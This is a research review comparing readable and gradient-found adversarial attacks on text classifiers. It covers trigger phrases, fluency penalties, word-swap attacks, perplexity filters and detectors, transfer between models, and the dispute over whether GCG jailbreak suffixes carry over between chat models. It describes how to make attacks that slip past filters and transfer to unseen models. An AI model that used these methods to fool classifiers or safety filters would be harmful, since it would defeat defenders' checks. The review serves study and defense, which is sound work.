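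The entailment row is of little use for measuring how much readability weakens an attack, because almost any text works there. The best random text did as well as either search. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the single word "sisters", picked from a random sample, cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%. The review rows are more informative because gradients made a large difference there, especially for negative reviews.

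Readable triggers may also have changed some true labels in the inference task. A reader can ignore an unconstrained trigger such as "cats rounds murder pandas in alien spacecraft mars" as noise, but "there is no", the three-word NUTS trigger for neutral pairs, reads like a clumsy denial in front of a hypothesis such as "A man is outside". The trigger "he was jailed" adds a claim that few premises support, so an entailed hypothesis may no longer follow. Song and colleagues asked people whether the texts looked natural, but not which labels were correct.

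### Do the triggers look natural?

For that study, Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected five judgements of each item. Shown the triggers alone, workers picked the NUTS trigger as more natural 77.78% of the time and the unconstrained one 10.93% of the time. When the triggers were attached to ordinary text, workers picked the NUTS version only 61.16% of the time.

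Other questions showed one text at a time and asked whether it was natural.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |
| With a NUTS trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| With an unconstrained trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |

NUTS therefore closes about a third of the gap between unconstrained triggers and real text. The judgements are probably noisy, since workers earned one cent per assignment and rated the unconstrained triggers as natural nearly a quarter of the time.

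Part of the remaining gap may come from the point where the trigger meets the review. The NUTS trigger "combined energy efficiency" cut accuracy on negative reviews to 19.96%, but a review that begins "combined energy efficiency Great character interaction" looks wrong even though each half is good English. The ranking scores the trigger's fluency without the review, so it cannot favour triggers that lead smoothly into one.

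NUTS also scored better on automatic measures, though some of the differences are tiny. One online grammar checker found errors in 12.50% of the words in the sentiment triggers from NUTS and 15.63% of those from the unconstrained search. Each method's six triggers total 32 words, so those percentages are consistent with four and five errors. A second checker reported 21.88% and 28.13% for the same triggers. The difference between the checkers was larger than the difference either one found between the methods.

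### Adding fluency to the loss

The other approach keeps the whole vocabulary available but penalizes unlikely text. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses it to rewrite individual texts. The search gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position. If a position is 70% "great" and 30% "fine", the classifier receives 0.7 times the embedding of "great" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "fine". The search can then take small steps, such as changing 70% to 69%, which it couldn't do by swapping whole tokens.

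It adjusts these probabilities to minimise

attack loss + λ₁ · language-model loss + λ₂ · difference in meaning

The first term, the attack loss, reaches zero when a wrong class beats the true one by a chosen margin. The second is the fluency penalty, and the third uses another model's embeddings to compare the new text with the original. After 100 steps, the search draws up to 100 texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels.

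With all three terms, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 93.0% to 3.0% on long movie reviews and from 97.3% to 4.7% on reviews of businesses. These results suggest that requiring fluency barely weakens the attack, but the examples show that it can change the text's meaning. In a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the fluent version replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" and changed the prediction from World to Business. Without the fluency term, the search kept "Turkey" there but produced non-words such as "Thecom" and "accessrage".

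Some edits probably changed the true label. In one inference pair, the premise is that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits, where these exist. The original hypothesis, that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum level, is labeled a contradiction. The search changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier's prediction changed to "entailment". But the contradiction came from the word "no", so a careful reader might agree that the new sentence does not contradict the premise. The penalty on changes in meaning did not prevent this, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding.

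Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, measured the cost of fluency more directly by running their attack with and without a language-model term. They looked for texts that a model wrongly judges to be similar to an unrelated text. The objective to maximise was

(1 − β) · similarity + β · log-probability of the text

where β sets the weight on fluency. They tried two fluent versions. One adds the language-model term to a gradient search over the whole text. The other has a language model write from left to right while gradients nudge its choice of each word.

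| Task | No fluency term | Fluency penalty | Language model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass as a paraphrase, news sentences | 97.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| Pass as a paraphrase, Quora questions | 97.3% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Become the top sentence in an article's summary | 99.4% | 90.7% | 30.4% |

The loss from requiring readable text ranges from zero to 69 percentage points, depending on the task and the method. An attacker can write many fluent sentences that a paraphrase model wrongly matches to a given sentence, but apparently far fewer that a summariser ranks above everything else in an article.

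For the middle column, Song, Rush and Shmatikov also restricted part of each text to frequent words, because language models give a low loss to repeated common words. The resulting texts score well on perplexity, but they end in strings like "a a to to to to", which make them less readable than without the restriction.

Researchers later extended fluent gradient search to chat models. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that requiring low perplexity reduced GCG's success rate on these models.

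### When a readable trigger states an opinion

Arockiaraj and colleagues report three-word triggers that are both readable and highly effective. They start from the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues and take the 100 best candidates for each position. They then keep only words that fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. Beam search then keeps the five versions with the highest score, where

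score = classifier loss − 0.00005 · perplexity + 5

The 5 is the same for every trigger, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The perplexity term also has little effect, except on extreme nonsense. Reducing a trigger's perplexity from 1,000 to 100 raises the score by only 0.045, while classifier losses range from 0 to 5. The triggers are therefore probably readable mostly because of the grammatical pattern.

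The table compares these triggers with simpler ones. For the random triggers, Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled triggers from the vocabulary and kept the most damaging ones.

| Method | Trigger on positive reviews | Accuracy | Trigger on negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91.0% | | 89.3% |
| Written by hand | "bad bad bad" | 37.8% | "positive positive" | 47.2% |
| Frequent words | "bad, much, characters" | 38.1% | "good, funny, comedy" | 44.2% |
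| Random words | "pointless sooooo lifeless" | 11.3% | "captivates unforgettable sensual" | 20.3% |
| Gradient search, no filters | "sucks lifeless lifeless" | 8.6% | "vividly thought-provoking captivating" | 9.3% |
| Gradient search with filters | such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" | 4% | such as "wondrously radiant vitality" | 12.1% |

On these numbers, making the triggers readable weakens the attack by three percentage points on negative reviews and strengthens it on positive ones. But almost every trigger in the table states an opinion, and a sentiment classifier is supposed to respond to opinions. A person who read "irredeemably disgusting garbage" before a glowing review might call the result mixed, sarcastic or negative. If so, the attack has failed, even though it is counted as a success in the accuracy figure.

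Gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion, so it can hardly cause this problem. Banning sentiment words also guards against it. With that ban, accuracy under the three-word NUTS triggers was 43.01% and 19.96%. Arockiaraj and colleagues used a different classifier, so the difference between their figures and the NUTS figures cannot be attributed to the ban alone. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not check how people would label the altered reviews.

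Judging by the baselines, little of the result depends on finding a weakness in the model. The phrase "bad bad bad", which anyone could write without seeing the classifier, removes more than half of the accuracy. Picking the best of some random words removes most of the rest. When Arockiaraj and colleagues combined random candidates with both filters, "next worthless misbegotten" reduced accuracy to 9.0%, so gradients lowered it by about five more points.

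Single results in this comparison may also be partly due to chance. With random candidates and only the grammatical filter, accuracy on positive reviews was 22.7%. With the perplexity term added, it fell to 9.0%. A term that penalises some triggers should not make the best one more damaging, so a different random draw could easily explain the drop.

### What filters and detectors catch

Readability matters to an attacker partly because a simple program can reject strange text, for example by checking how common its words are. This check works well on unconstrained triggers, which tend to use rare words. It works less well on NUTS triggers, whose word frequencies are much closer to normal, and it should not flag common phrases like "nobody" or "there is no".

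A perplexity filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more real texts. Song, Rush and Shmatikov set it to catch 90% of their attacks and measured how many real texts the filter rejected.

| Real text | No fluency term | Fluency penalty | Language model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% |
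| Quora questions | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| News articles for summary | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% |

The filter removes the gibberish while discarding almost no real text. To stop fluent attacks on the news sentences, it would have to discard nearly everything. Quora questions are easier to protect, but the filter would still discard one real question in five, making it useless for most purposes.

Another way to score such a filter is by the probability that a random attack text has a higher perplexity than a random real one. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Fluent attack passages in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) gave scores of 0.548 and 0.760 on two sets of general questions. The score on financial questions was only 0.197 because the real passages were harder to predict, so a filter for high perplexity would mostly reject real text there.

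A defender can also ask a language model to score a text's readability directly. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) found that this caused few false alarms when used against an earlier attack, whereas a perplexity filter always caused many.

More recent detectors look at how the classifier processes the text. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) uses gradients to rank the words by importance, then hides each of the top 20 in turn and measures how far the model's embedding of the whole text moves. A small network then uses the pattern of movements to classify the text as adversarial or ordinary. Hiding a word moved the embedding about twice as far in adversarial texts as in ordinary ones (a ratio of 1.93). The ratio was 1.88 for randomly chosen words, so the whole adversarial text seems to be less stable, not just the altered words.

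The GPS detector classified 75.5% to 96.8% of texts correctly across 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, averaging 88.5%. It did best against DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Its five lowest results were all against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacements that fit the context. So this detector is also less accurate on fluent edits, even though it does not measure fluency. A version trained only on misspellings had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.943 on new misspellings but 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

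Half of the test texts were adversarial, which makes these results look better than they would in use. Tuck and Verma do not report false alarms separately. If the detector were wrong on 11.5% of both adversarial and ordinary texts, and one text in a hundred were an attack, then in 10,000 texts it would catch about 88 attacks and raise about 1,140 false alarms. The tests covered only word swaps and misspellings, so they don't show whether GPS would detect a trigger or a sentence that a person wrote from a feature description.

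### What readers notice in swapped words

Most word-swapping attacks do not use gradients, but they show which parts of readability are hard to achieve even when an attack starts from a real sentence. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. When told how many words had changed, they correctly identified 52.38% of the changed words.

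The nine programs they compared fail in different ways. For five of them, the table shows the share of texts that readers suspected and the share that readers gave the original label.

| Program | Suspected of alteration | Given the original label |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched text) | 21.4% | 88.8% |
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
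| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% |

BAE and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit the sentence. The results look more natural than TextFooler's, but readers often give them a different label from the original. "Great" and "dull" fit equally well in "a ___ film", so a word can fit the sentence and still reverse the review's meaning. FGA does well on both measures, perhaps partly because it changes at most a fifth of the words, and readers grew more suspicious as more words changed.

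Readers were more suspicious of altered texts when the meaning was unclear, but less suspicious when they saw grammatical errors. They suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. They suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none, perhaps because they expect people to make mistakes. A search that uses a grammar checker to avoid suspicion may therefore be optimizing the wrong property. Automatic checkers also miss much of what readers report. One found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while readers said that the program had introduced errors in 40.6%.

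Studies by an attack's own designers can make it look better than other studies do. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the program that FGA speeds up, reports that people classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether the same program preserved a text's meaning, the average answer was 2.70 out of 5. These findings can both be true, as with TextFooler. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that the language was often unnatural and that the edits often failed to preserve the original label.

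Morris and colleagues also worked out which requirement costs an attacker the most. Their stricter version of TextFooler used a grammar checker and two limits on meaning, one comparing each new word with the old one and the other comparing the whole sentences. On short movie reviews, where the original program succeeded 86.6% of the time, they removed one requirement at a time:

| Requirement removed | Success rate |
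|---|---|
| None | 10.6% |
| Correct grammar | 11.6% |
| Similar sentence meaning | 28.7% |
| Similar word meaning | 52.9% |

Requiring correct grammar lowered the attack's success rate by one percentage point, and almost all the rest of the loss came from requiring the text to keep its meaning. Readers also found it harder to tell altered reviews from real ones. Their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

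NUTS lost 6 to 24 percentage points on reviews, while the stricter word swaps lost 76. NUTS may have lost less because a trigger doesn't change the review's own words.

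## Which attacks work better, and which carry over to other models?

No published study appears to have compared text written from feature descriptions with text found by gradient search under the same conditions. Dugan and colleagues, who ran the largest test of feature descriptions, compared them with generic rewriting. Bricken and colleagues compared their formatting requests with phrases taken from raw activations. Success rates from separate studies can't show which method works better, because the studies usually differ in several conditions.

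### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The two kinds of attack need to be compared on the same classifier. Ten-word gradient triggers reduced the accuracy of Wallace and colleagues' sentiment classifier to 13% on positive reviews. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports 0.4% accuracy for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, under ten-token triggers. A readable attack that reduced accuracy to 5% would be more effective than the gradient attack on the first classifier but less effective on the second.

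A fair comparison also requires the attackers to have comparable access. A gradient search uses the model's weights, an attack built from features uses the model's activations and someone's descriptions of the features, and an attack built from word counts uses only the training data. If the attack with the most access works best, its access may be the reason.

Text length matters because longer triggers do more damage. For word swaps, the equivalent is the share of words that the attacker may change.

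The success rate also depends on the number of tries, which is easier to overlook. Suppose one phrase in ten fools a classifier. Testing 20 phrases and keeping the best raises the chance of success from 10% to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), without any more knowledge of the classifier. NUTS chose each trigger from 256 candidates, while a person writing from a description may try only a handful.

Universal triggers should be compared with other universal triggers, since an edit that only has to work on one review is easier to find. Someone also has to check the true labels of the changed texts from both attacks. Otherwise, the comparison favors whichever method changes the meaning more often.

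### Cue words against gradient-found words

Wallace and colleagues provide the closest available comparison. They chose some words for their inference triggers by gradient search and others only by how strongly the words are associated with a label in the training data. The second method resembles a feature-derived attack because a person could pick a word from a list of these associations, but it uses no features from inside the model.

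The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, the Decomposable Attention model, on entailment pairs when a single word is added before the hypothesis.

| Word | Chosen by | Label it pushes towards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added word | | | 89.46% |
| tv | Word counts | Contradiction | 1.45% |
| no | Word counts | Contradiction | 2.26% |
| naked | Word counts | Contradiction | 3.77% |
| nobody | Gradient search | Contradiction | 0.15% |
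| never | Gradient search | Contradiction | 1.07% |
| sad | Gradient search | Neutral | 0.50% |
| scared | Gradient search | Neutral | 0.74% |
| championship | Gradient search | Neutral | 0.06% |

The gradient search works better, but by less than four percentage points out of a fall of almost 90. It also had the advantage of using gradients from this classifier and a second one. Only two of its five words, "nobody" and "never", push towards the same label as the cue words, while the other three push towards "neutral". "Nobody" is at the top of the word-count ranking for contradiction, so someone working from the counts would have found the better of those two words first.

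"Tv" is the most convincing of the cue words because, unlike "no" or "nobody", it can hardly change the true label.

Cue words do much worse in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues drew them at random from the ten words most strongly associated with each question type and placed them around the false answer. The table gives the success rates against BiDAF, the model they used for the gradient search.

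| Question | False answer alone | With cue words | With gradient-found words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Averaged over the four types, the cue words raised the success rate from 15% to 19%, and the gradient-found words raised it to 43%. The cue words performed this poorly even though Wallace and colleagues made 20 random triggers for each type and kept the one that worked best across five models, including BiDAF.

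The two tasks differ in what the attacker has to imitate. An inference classifier gives one label to the whole premise-hypothesis pair, and a single word anywhere in the hypothesis can push it towards a particular label. Counting how often words occur with each label measures this effect almost exactly. A reading-comprehension model selects a phrase in the paragraph based on its type and the words around it. The counts identify words that tend to occur near real answers, but not how to arrange them.

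The arrangement of a trigger's words can matter a lot, as the "why" triggers show. Both contain "because", but only a colon separates it from the false answer in the gradient-found trigger, while five other words come between them in the cue-word trigger. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words of the gradient-found trigger, its average success rate fell from 31.6% to 1.7%.

The gradient search had in effect found a template into which an answer can be inserted. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in a "where" trigger still gave a 49.2% success rate. A person could probably write such a template after working out that the model selects place names next to certain words. Handwritten templates would be a fairer test of readable attacks than random draws from a word list, but nobody seems to have tried them.

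### Word swaps from counts and from models

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar comparison for attacks that replace words with synonyms. None of the methods uses gradients, but the conditions are close to equal. All the methods attack the same 63 classifiers, take synonyms from the same dictionary, and may change up to 30% of the words.

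Their simplest method uses only word counts. It scores a swap by how far it moves the text's words away from the true label and towards the other labels:

score = [PMI(old word, true label) − PMI(new word, true label)] + [PMI(new word, other label) − PMI(old word, other label)]

With more than two classes, the second bracket becomes a sum over all the other labels. In the movie reviews, "toilet" has a score of 6.478 with "negative" and 0 with "positive", and "bathroom" has the reverse. Swapping "toilet" for "bathroom" in a negative review therefore scores 6.478 + 6.478 = 12.956. A reader would see no difference in sentiment between the two words, so the score reflects only a pattern in the dataset.

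A second method measures how each swap changes the average output of six classifiers and turns the results into a fixed list of rules. Like the first, it needs no access to the target model. The other two methods, PWWS and a genetic algorithm, test swaps on the target.

| Method | Queries to the target | Success on news | Success on movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 79.0% |
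| Rules from six classifiers | 0 | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| PWWS | 176 (news), 98 (reviews) | 69.1% | 92.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 381 (news), 131 (reviews) | 82.4% | 95.8% |

Counts alone achieve most of the possible success on movie reviews but less than half of it on news. Against the BERT family of pretrained models, they succeed on 19.7% of news articles and 45.1% of reviews, compared with 65.5% and 92.8% for the genetic algorithm. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the rules work better than the counts because a model's outputs also reflect the context of each swap.

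The rules keep changing words until they reach the 30% limit, whereas a program that can query the target can stop as soon as the target's answer changes. The four methods may therefore change different numbers of words, even though they share the same limit.

A larger worry is whether the reviews' true labels still hold after the swaps. The synonym dictionary allows "average" to become "mediocre", which makes a favourable review less favourable. The 45.1% success rate on BERT-type models is also surprising given the later finding that removing words such as "superb", while keeping the review's opinion, barely affected BERT. One explanation is that some swaps changed the opinion, which Morris and colleagues found to be common in word-swapping attacks.

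### Measuring transfer

An attack's success rate on a new model should be compared with that of attacks made on a second copy of that model, trained from different random starting weights. Yuan and colleagues give an example with three models. Attacks made on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. Attacks made on a second copy of A fool A 90% of the time, and the equivalent figure for B is 60%. C's attacks therefore fall 20 points below the baseline on A but only 10 points below it on B, even though they fool A more often.

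Single-word triggers for inference transfer almost perfectly. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using two classifiers, then tested transfer on a third, which used ELMo embeddings. Each of the five best words for entailment pairs cut the third classifier's accuracy from 90.88% to between 0.15% and 1.01%. On contradiction pairs, where triggers work poorly, its accuracy fell by 19 points on average, slightly more than for either classifier used in the search. This was an easy test of transfer, because the third classifier was trained on the same data and differs from one of the first two only in its embeddings.

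Reading-comprehension triggers lose much more effectiveness on other models. The next table gives their average success rate on three models that the search did not use. One has a different design from BiDAF, and the other two are versions of BiDAF with different word representations.

| Question | False answer alone | With cue words | Gradient search on one model | Gradient search on two models |
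|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 8.6% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 23.2% |
| When | 17.8% | 21.4% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| Where | 2.1% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 17.8% |
| Why | 5.4% | 0.0% | 28.2% | 28.2% |

The gradient-found "where" trigger falls from 46.7% on BiDAF to 8.2% on the other models, while the cue-word trigger falls only from 19.9% to 15.3%. For "who" and "where" questions, the cue words do better on the other models than the trigger found by gradient search on one model. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an attack built from the data might transfer better than one tuned to a model, though the results for "why" questions suggest the opposite. The evidence is weak because Wallace and colleagues chose the best of the 20 cue-word triggers partly by its success on these three models.

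The false-answer column shows that a date alone fools the other models on 17.8% of "when" questions, so most of the gradient trigger's apparent transfer would have happened without the words found by gradient search.

### Readable triggers on new models and new data

Song and colleagues tested how well their NUTS triggers transfer between two kinds of sentiment classifier, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word) and one based on BERT. They also tested transfer between LSTMs trained on two sets of movie reviews: SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains much longer reviews. The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

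| Trigger made on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| SST | IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| IMDB | SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

For comparison, the eight-word NUTS triggers lowered accuracy by 62 points on positive reviews and 74 points on negative ones when used against the LSTM they were made on. So a fluent trigger keeps some of its effect on a new model or a new set of reviews, but usually less than half. Testing random phrases of the same length would show how much of each drop comes just from putting irrelevant words in front of a review.

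Neither kind of classifier is consistently the better source of transferable triggers, since those made on BERT transferred better on positive reviews and those made on the LSTM transferred better on negative ones. Yuan and colleagues found a clearer pattern with synonym swaps in news articles. The table shows how many of the successful attacks on one type of model also fooled another. The diagonal mostly compares different models of the same type.

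| Attack made on | LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

A CNN, or convolutional network, detects short patterns of neighbouring words. Attacks on the older networks seldom fool the BERT family, and some of the 17% to 19% may be articles that those models get wrong without any attack. Yuan and colleagues observed that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, while the other models often depend on a few keywords, so changing those words fools them more easily.

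They also varied one property of the models at a time. Differences in tokenisation (how a model splits text into tokens) reduced transfer the most, followed by differences in general design, word embeddings and size. When the models differed in tokenisation, PWWS attacks on news transferred 28.6 points less well than between two copies of one model. The drop was 6.6 points when the models differed in size.

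Tokens might matter so much because, as one of the swaps suggests, a model with a fixed list of words may treat "splendiferous" as a rare or unknown entry, whereas a model that processes characters can still detect its resemblance to "splendid". The kind of attack also matters, since the genetic algorithm's attacks lost only 3 points from the same difference in tokenisation.

### Overfitting to the source model

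A gradient search favors any trigger that lowers the loss on the model it uses, whether or not other models share the weakness. Suppose one trigger exploits a common cue and reduces the loss by 4 on any model. A second trigger exploits the same cue less well, reducing the loss by 2, but also exploits a quirk of model A that reduces it by another 3. A search on A alone picks the second trigger because it reduces the loss by 5 in total. On any other model, that trigger reduces the loss by only 2, compared with 4 for the first.

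If the search uses the average score over models A and B, the first trigger scores 4 and the second scores (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, so the search picks the first, which transfers. Attacking an ensemble, a group of models treated as one, tends to help because averaging over more models reduces the influence of one model's quirks but not of weaknesses they all share.

Wallace and colleagues repeated the search for reading-comprehension triggers with two copies of BiDAF trained from different random starting weights. For "who" questions, the new trigger's success rate fell from 48.3% to 34.4% on the original BiDAF but rose on all three of the other models. Across "who", "when" and "where" questions, the success rate on those three models rose in seven of nine cases. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger as before.

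Deleting tokens gives more direct evidence of overfitting. Removing any token from these triggers made them less effective on BiDAF, but removing some tokens made them much more effective on the ELMo version. For example, shortening the two-model "where" trigger to "where new york where where where" raised its success rate on the ELMo version from 30.7% to 51.3%. The deleted words and punctuation had helped only against the model that the search targeted.

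Wallace and colleagues found these shorter triggers by querying the ELMo model. Someone without access to that model wouldn't know which tokens to delete, so 51.3% doesn't represent their success rate.

Larger ensembles can produce attacks that transfer very widely. Yuan and colleagues selected small groups of varied models and attacked the average of their outputs. These attacks sometimes fooled a model outside the group more often than attacks made on a second copy of that model did. Using more than six models brought little further benefit.

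Rules extracted from such an ensemble could produce readable text that fooled all 63 models. One altered news story about job cuts at Nortel Networks replaced "Networks" with "Web" and "executives" with "administrators". It reads oddly, but few people would doubt that it is business news.

On sentence inference, the rules made with a six-model ensemble succeeded 68.4% to 73.8% of the time against three models not used to make them. TextFooler, which queried each target about 24 times per text, succeeded 67.7% to 75.8% of the time. In this test, readable word swaps prepared in advance worked about as well as swaps tailored to the target. The rules were derived from the models' behaviour rather than from descriptions of features, and the synonym dictionary was the main safeguard against swaps that changed a text's true label.

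### The dispute over GCG strings

The strongest claims about transfer concern the unreadable strings that GCG finds for chat models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, reported that strings found on open models often worked on other models, including closed commercial ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reproduced part of this result but found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models, even between two sizes of the same model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that transfer occurs but depends on the models, the prompt and the string, and that it can be stronger from one model to another than in reverse.

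These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Some strings transfer to some models, but that doesn't make transfer reliable for a new string and a new model. Suppose an attacker makes ten strings and one of them works on a second model. The success rate is 100% if the attack counts as successful when any string works, but 10% if it is averaged over the strings. The later evidence is a reason not to expect any given string to transfer, but an attacker with many strings might still find one that does.

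The tests of triggers on sentiment and inference classifiers don't show whether attacks carry over between chat models. In those tests, the source and target models were usually trained on the same labelled examples, which makes them unusually likely to share a weakness. Chat models from different developers have less in common, and their developers train them in different ways to refuse requests.

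### Do models trained on similar data share the same cues?

If models learn the same cues from similar data, an attack that exploits one of those cues should transfer between them. A person reading feature descriptions can choose a cue that looks general and ignore odd ones, whereas a gradient search selects any text that works on the model being attacked. By this argument, feature-derived attacks should transfer better than gradient-based ones.

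The word "nobody" is the best example of an attack that can be built from interpreted features and carries over to other models. It worked on all three inference classifiers that Wallace and colleagues tested, and Mu and Andreas later found a neuron for it in another model trained on the same data. But a gradient search had also found the word, and it transferred just as well. The transfer seems to come from a cue that the models share, however the attacker finds it. Feature descriptions would help only if they led attackers to such cues more often.

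In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, the six inference cues that both BERT and RoBERTa used are more common in the training data than the three that only BERT used. Each shared cue occurs in at least 6.4% of the training examples with its label, and the most frequent occurs in 88.5%. The three that only BERT used occur in 4.2%, 2.0% and 1.6%. With only ten cues this could be chance, but it makes sense that two models would both learn a frequent pattern and differ on a rare one.

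In classifiers that detect toxic online comments, both models relied on all ten cues. Removing frequent uses of "you", for example, lowered the probability of "toxic" by 39.7 points in BERT and 40.1 in RoBERTa. For nine of the ten cues, the two models' figures differed by less than two points. Some of these cues, such as insults, are part of what makes a comment toxic, so any good classifier should respond to them. As in the inference test, the edits could also remove several cues at once, which would make the two models look alike even if they relied on different cues within the same comment.

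The strongest evidence against the argument comes from models trained in nearly the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same inference data. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test pairs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

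McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on the HANS pairs. On pairs that only swap the subject and object, like the sentences about the dog and the man, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

An attacker who found an overlap feature in one copy and wrote sentences of this kind would therefore fool the most vulnerable copy every time and the most resistant one about a third of the time. The attacker could not tell from the training data or the usual test score which copies were vulnerable. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the copies into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

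The same experiment also gives evidence that the copies share weaknesses. They performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of HANS pairs. On the ordinary test set, all 100 got the same 526 pairs wrong, about a third of the roughly 1,570 errors that each copy made. Some of those pairs have high word overlap without entailment, but others are arguably mislabeled, so the models' answers to them may be right.

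*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that different strings found by gradient search activate overlapping sets of features, with about four times as much overlap as random texts. This could explain why attacks transfer if other models have matching features, but overlap within one model doesn't show that they do. The work on superposition showed that two models can also share an attack when their features are arranged differently.

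Few studies test feature-derived attacks directly on a second model. The workshop paper on safety monitors reports one success. In the scene classifiers of Mu and Andreas, blue water fooled many networks, but the igloo fooled only one. An attacker might have predicted that difference by checking how often the training photographs show blue water in grottoes or igloos in clean rooms.

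## How can each kind of attack help a defender, and can feature descriptions be trusted?

A defender who learns that "nobody" pushes an inference classifier towards "contradiction" knows which word to rebalance in the training data. The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "negative", but a defender can't tell from it what made the classifier vulnerable. They can still filter out such strings by their perplexity or train the classifier on them.

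### Balancing a named cue

In the invented collection with 10,000 hypotheses per label, "nobody" occurred in 2 entailed, 8 neutral and 290 contradictory hypotheses. Writing 288 more entailed pairs and 282 more neutral pairs with the word would bring all three counts to 290. The PMI between "nobody" and "contradiction" would fall from 1.06 to 0.02, so the word would hardly help a classifier guess the label. Deleting pairs could also balance the counts, without any new writing, but would leave only two uses of the word under each label.

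The classifier may also have learned a pattern broader than one word. BERT and RoBERTa relied on negation in general, so "never" might still fool them after someone had balanced the training data for "nobody".

Liu, Schwartz and Smith tested a related repair in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), which Arockiaraj and colleagues summarise. They fine-tuned inference and question-answering models on some examples from test sets built around known weaknesses. Accuracy improved greatly on the sets for word overlap and negation, but hardly changed on those for spelling errors and mismatched lengths. For numerical reasoning and adversarial questions, the models improved on the test set but got worse on the original data. Removing the formatting feature from the classifier of harmful prompts also made it perform worse on most of its synthetic test sets. A defender who knows about a weakness may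 therefore still be unable to fix it without making the model worse elsewhere.

### Retraining on triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to repair a sentiment classifier without naming a cue. In each round, they searched for a new trigger that made negative reviews look positive. They then added triggers from their growing collection to the start of training reviews, kept the original labels, and retrained the classifier for up to five passes through the data. The 100 rounds took about two hours.

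| Reviews used for retraining | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Originals, plus 60% of them with triggers | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Originals, plus all of them with triggers | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

Their abstract gives the improvement in accuracy as 0.12 to 0.48. The 0.12 matches the original classifier's accuracy under their best readable trigger, but the repair experiment started from 0.03.

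The procedure generates a new trigger in every round, so the last column appears to measure new attacks on the retrained classifier. The best version still misclassifies more than half of the attacked reviews but loses no accuracy on ordinary ones.

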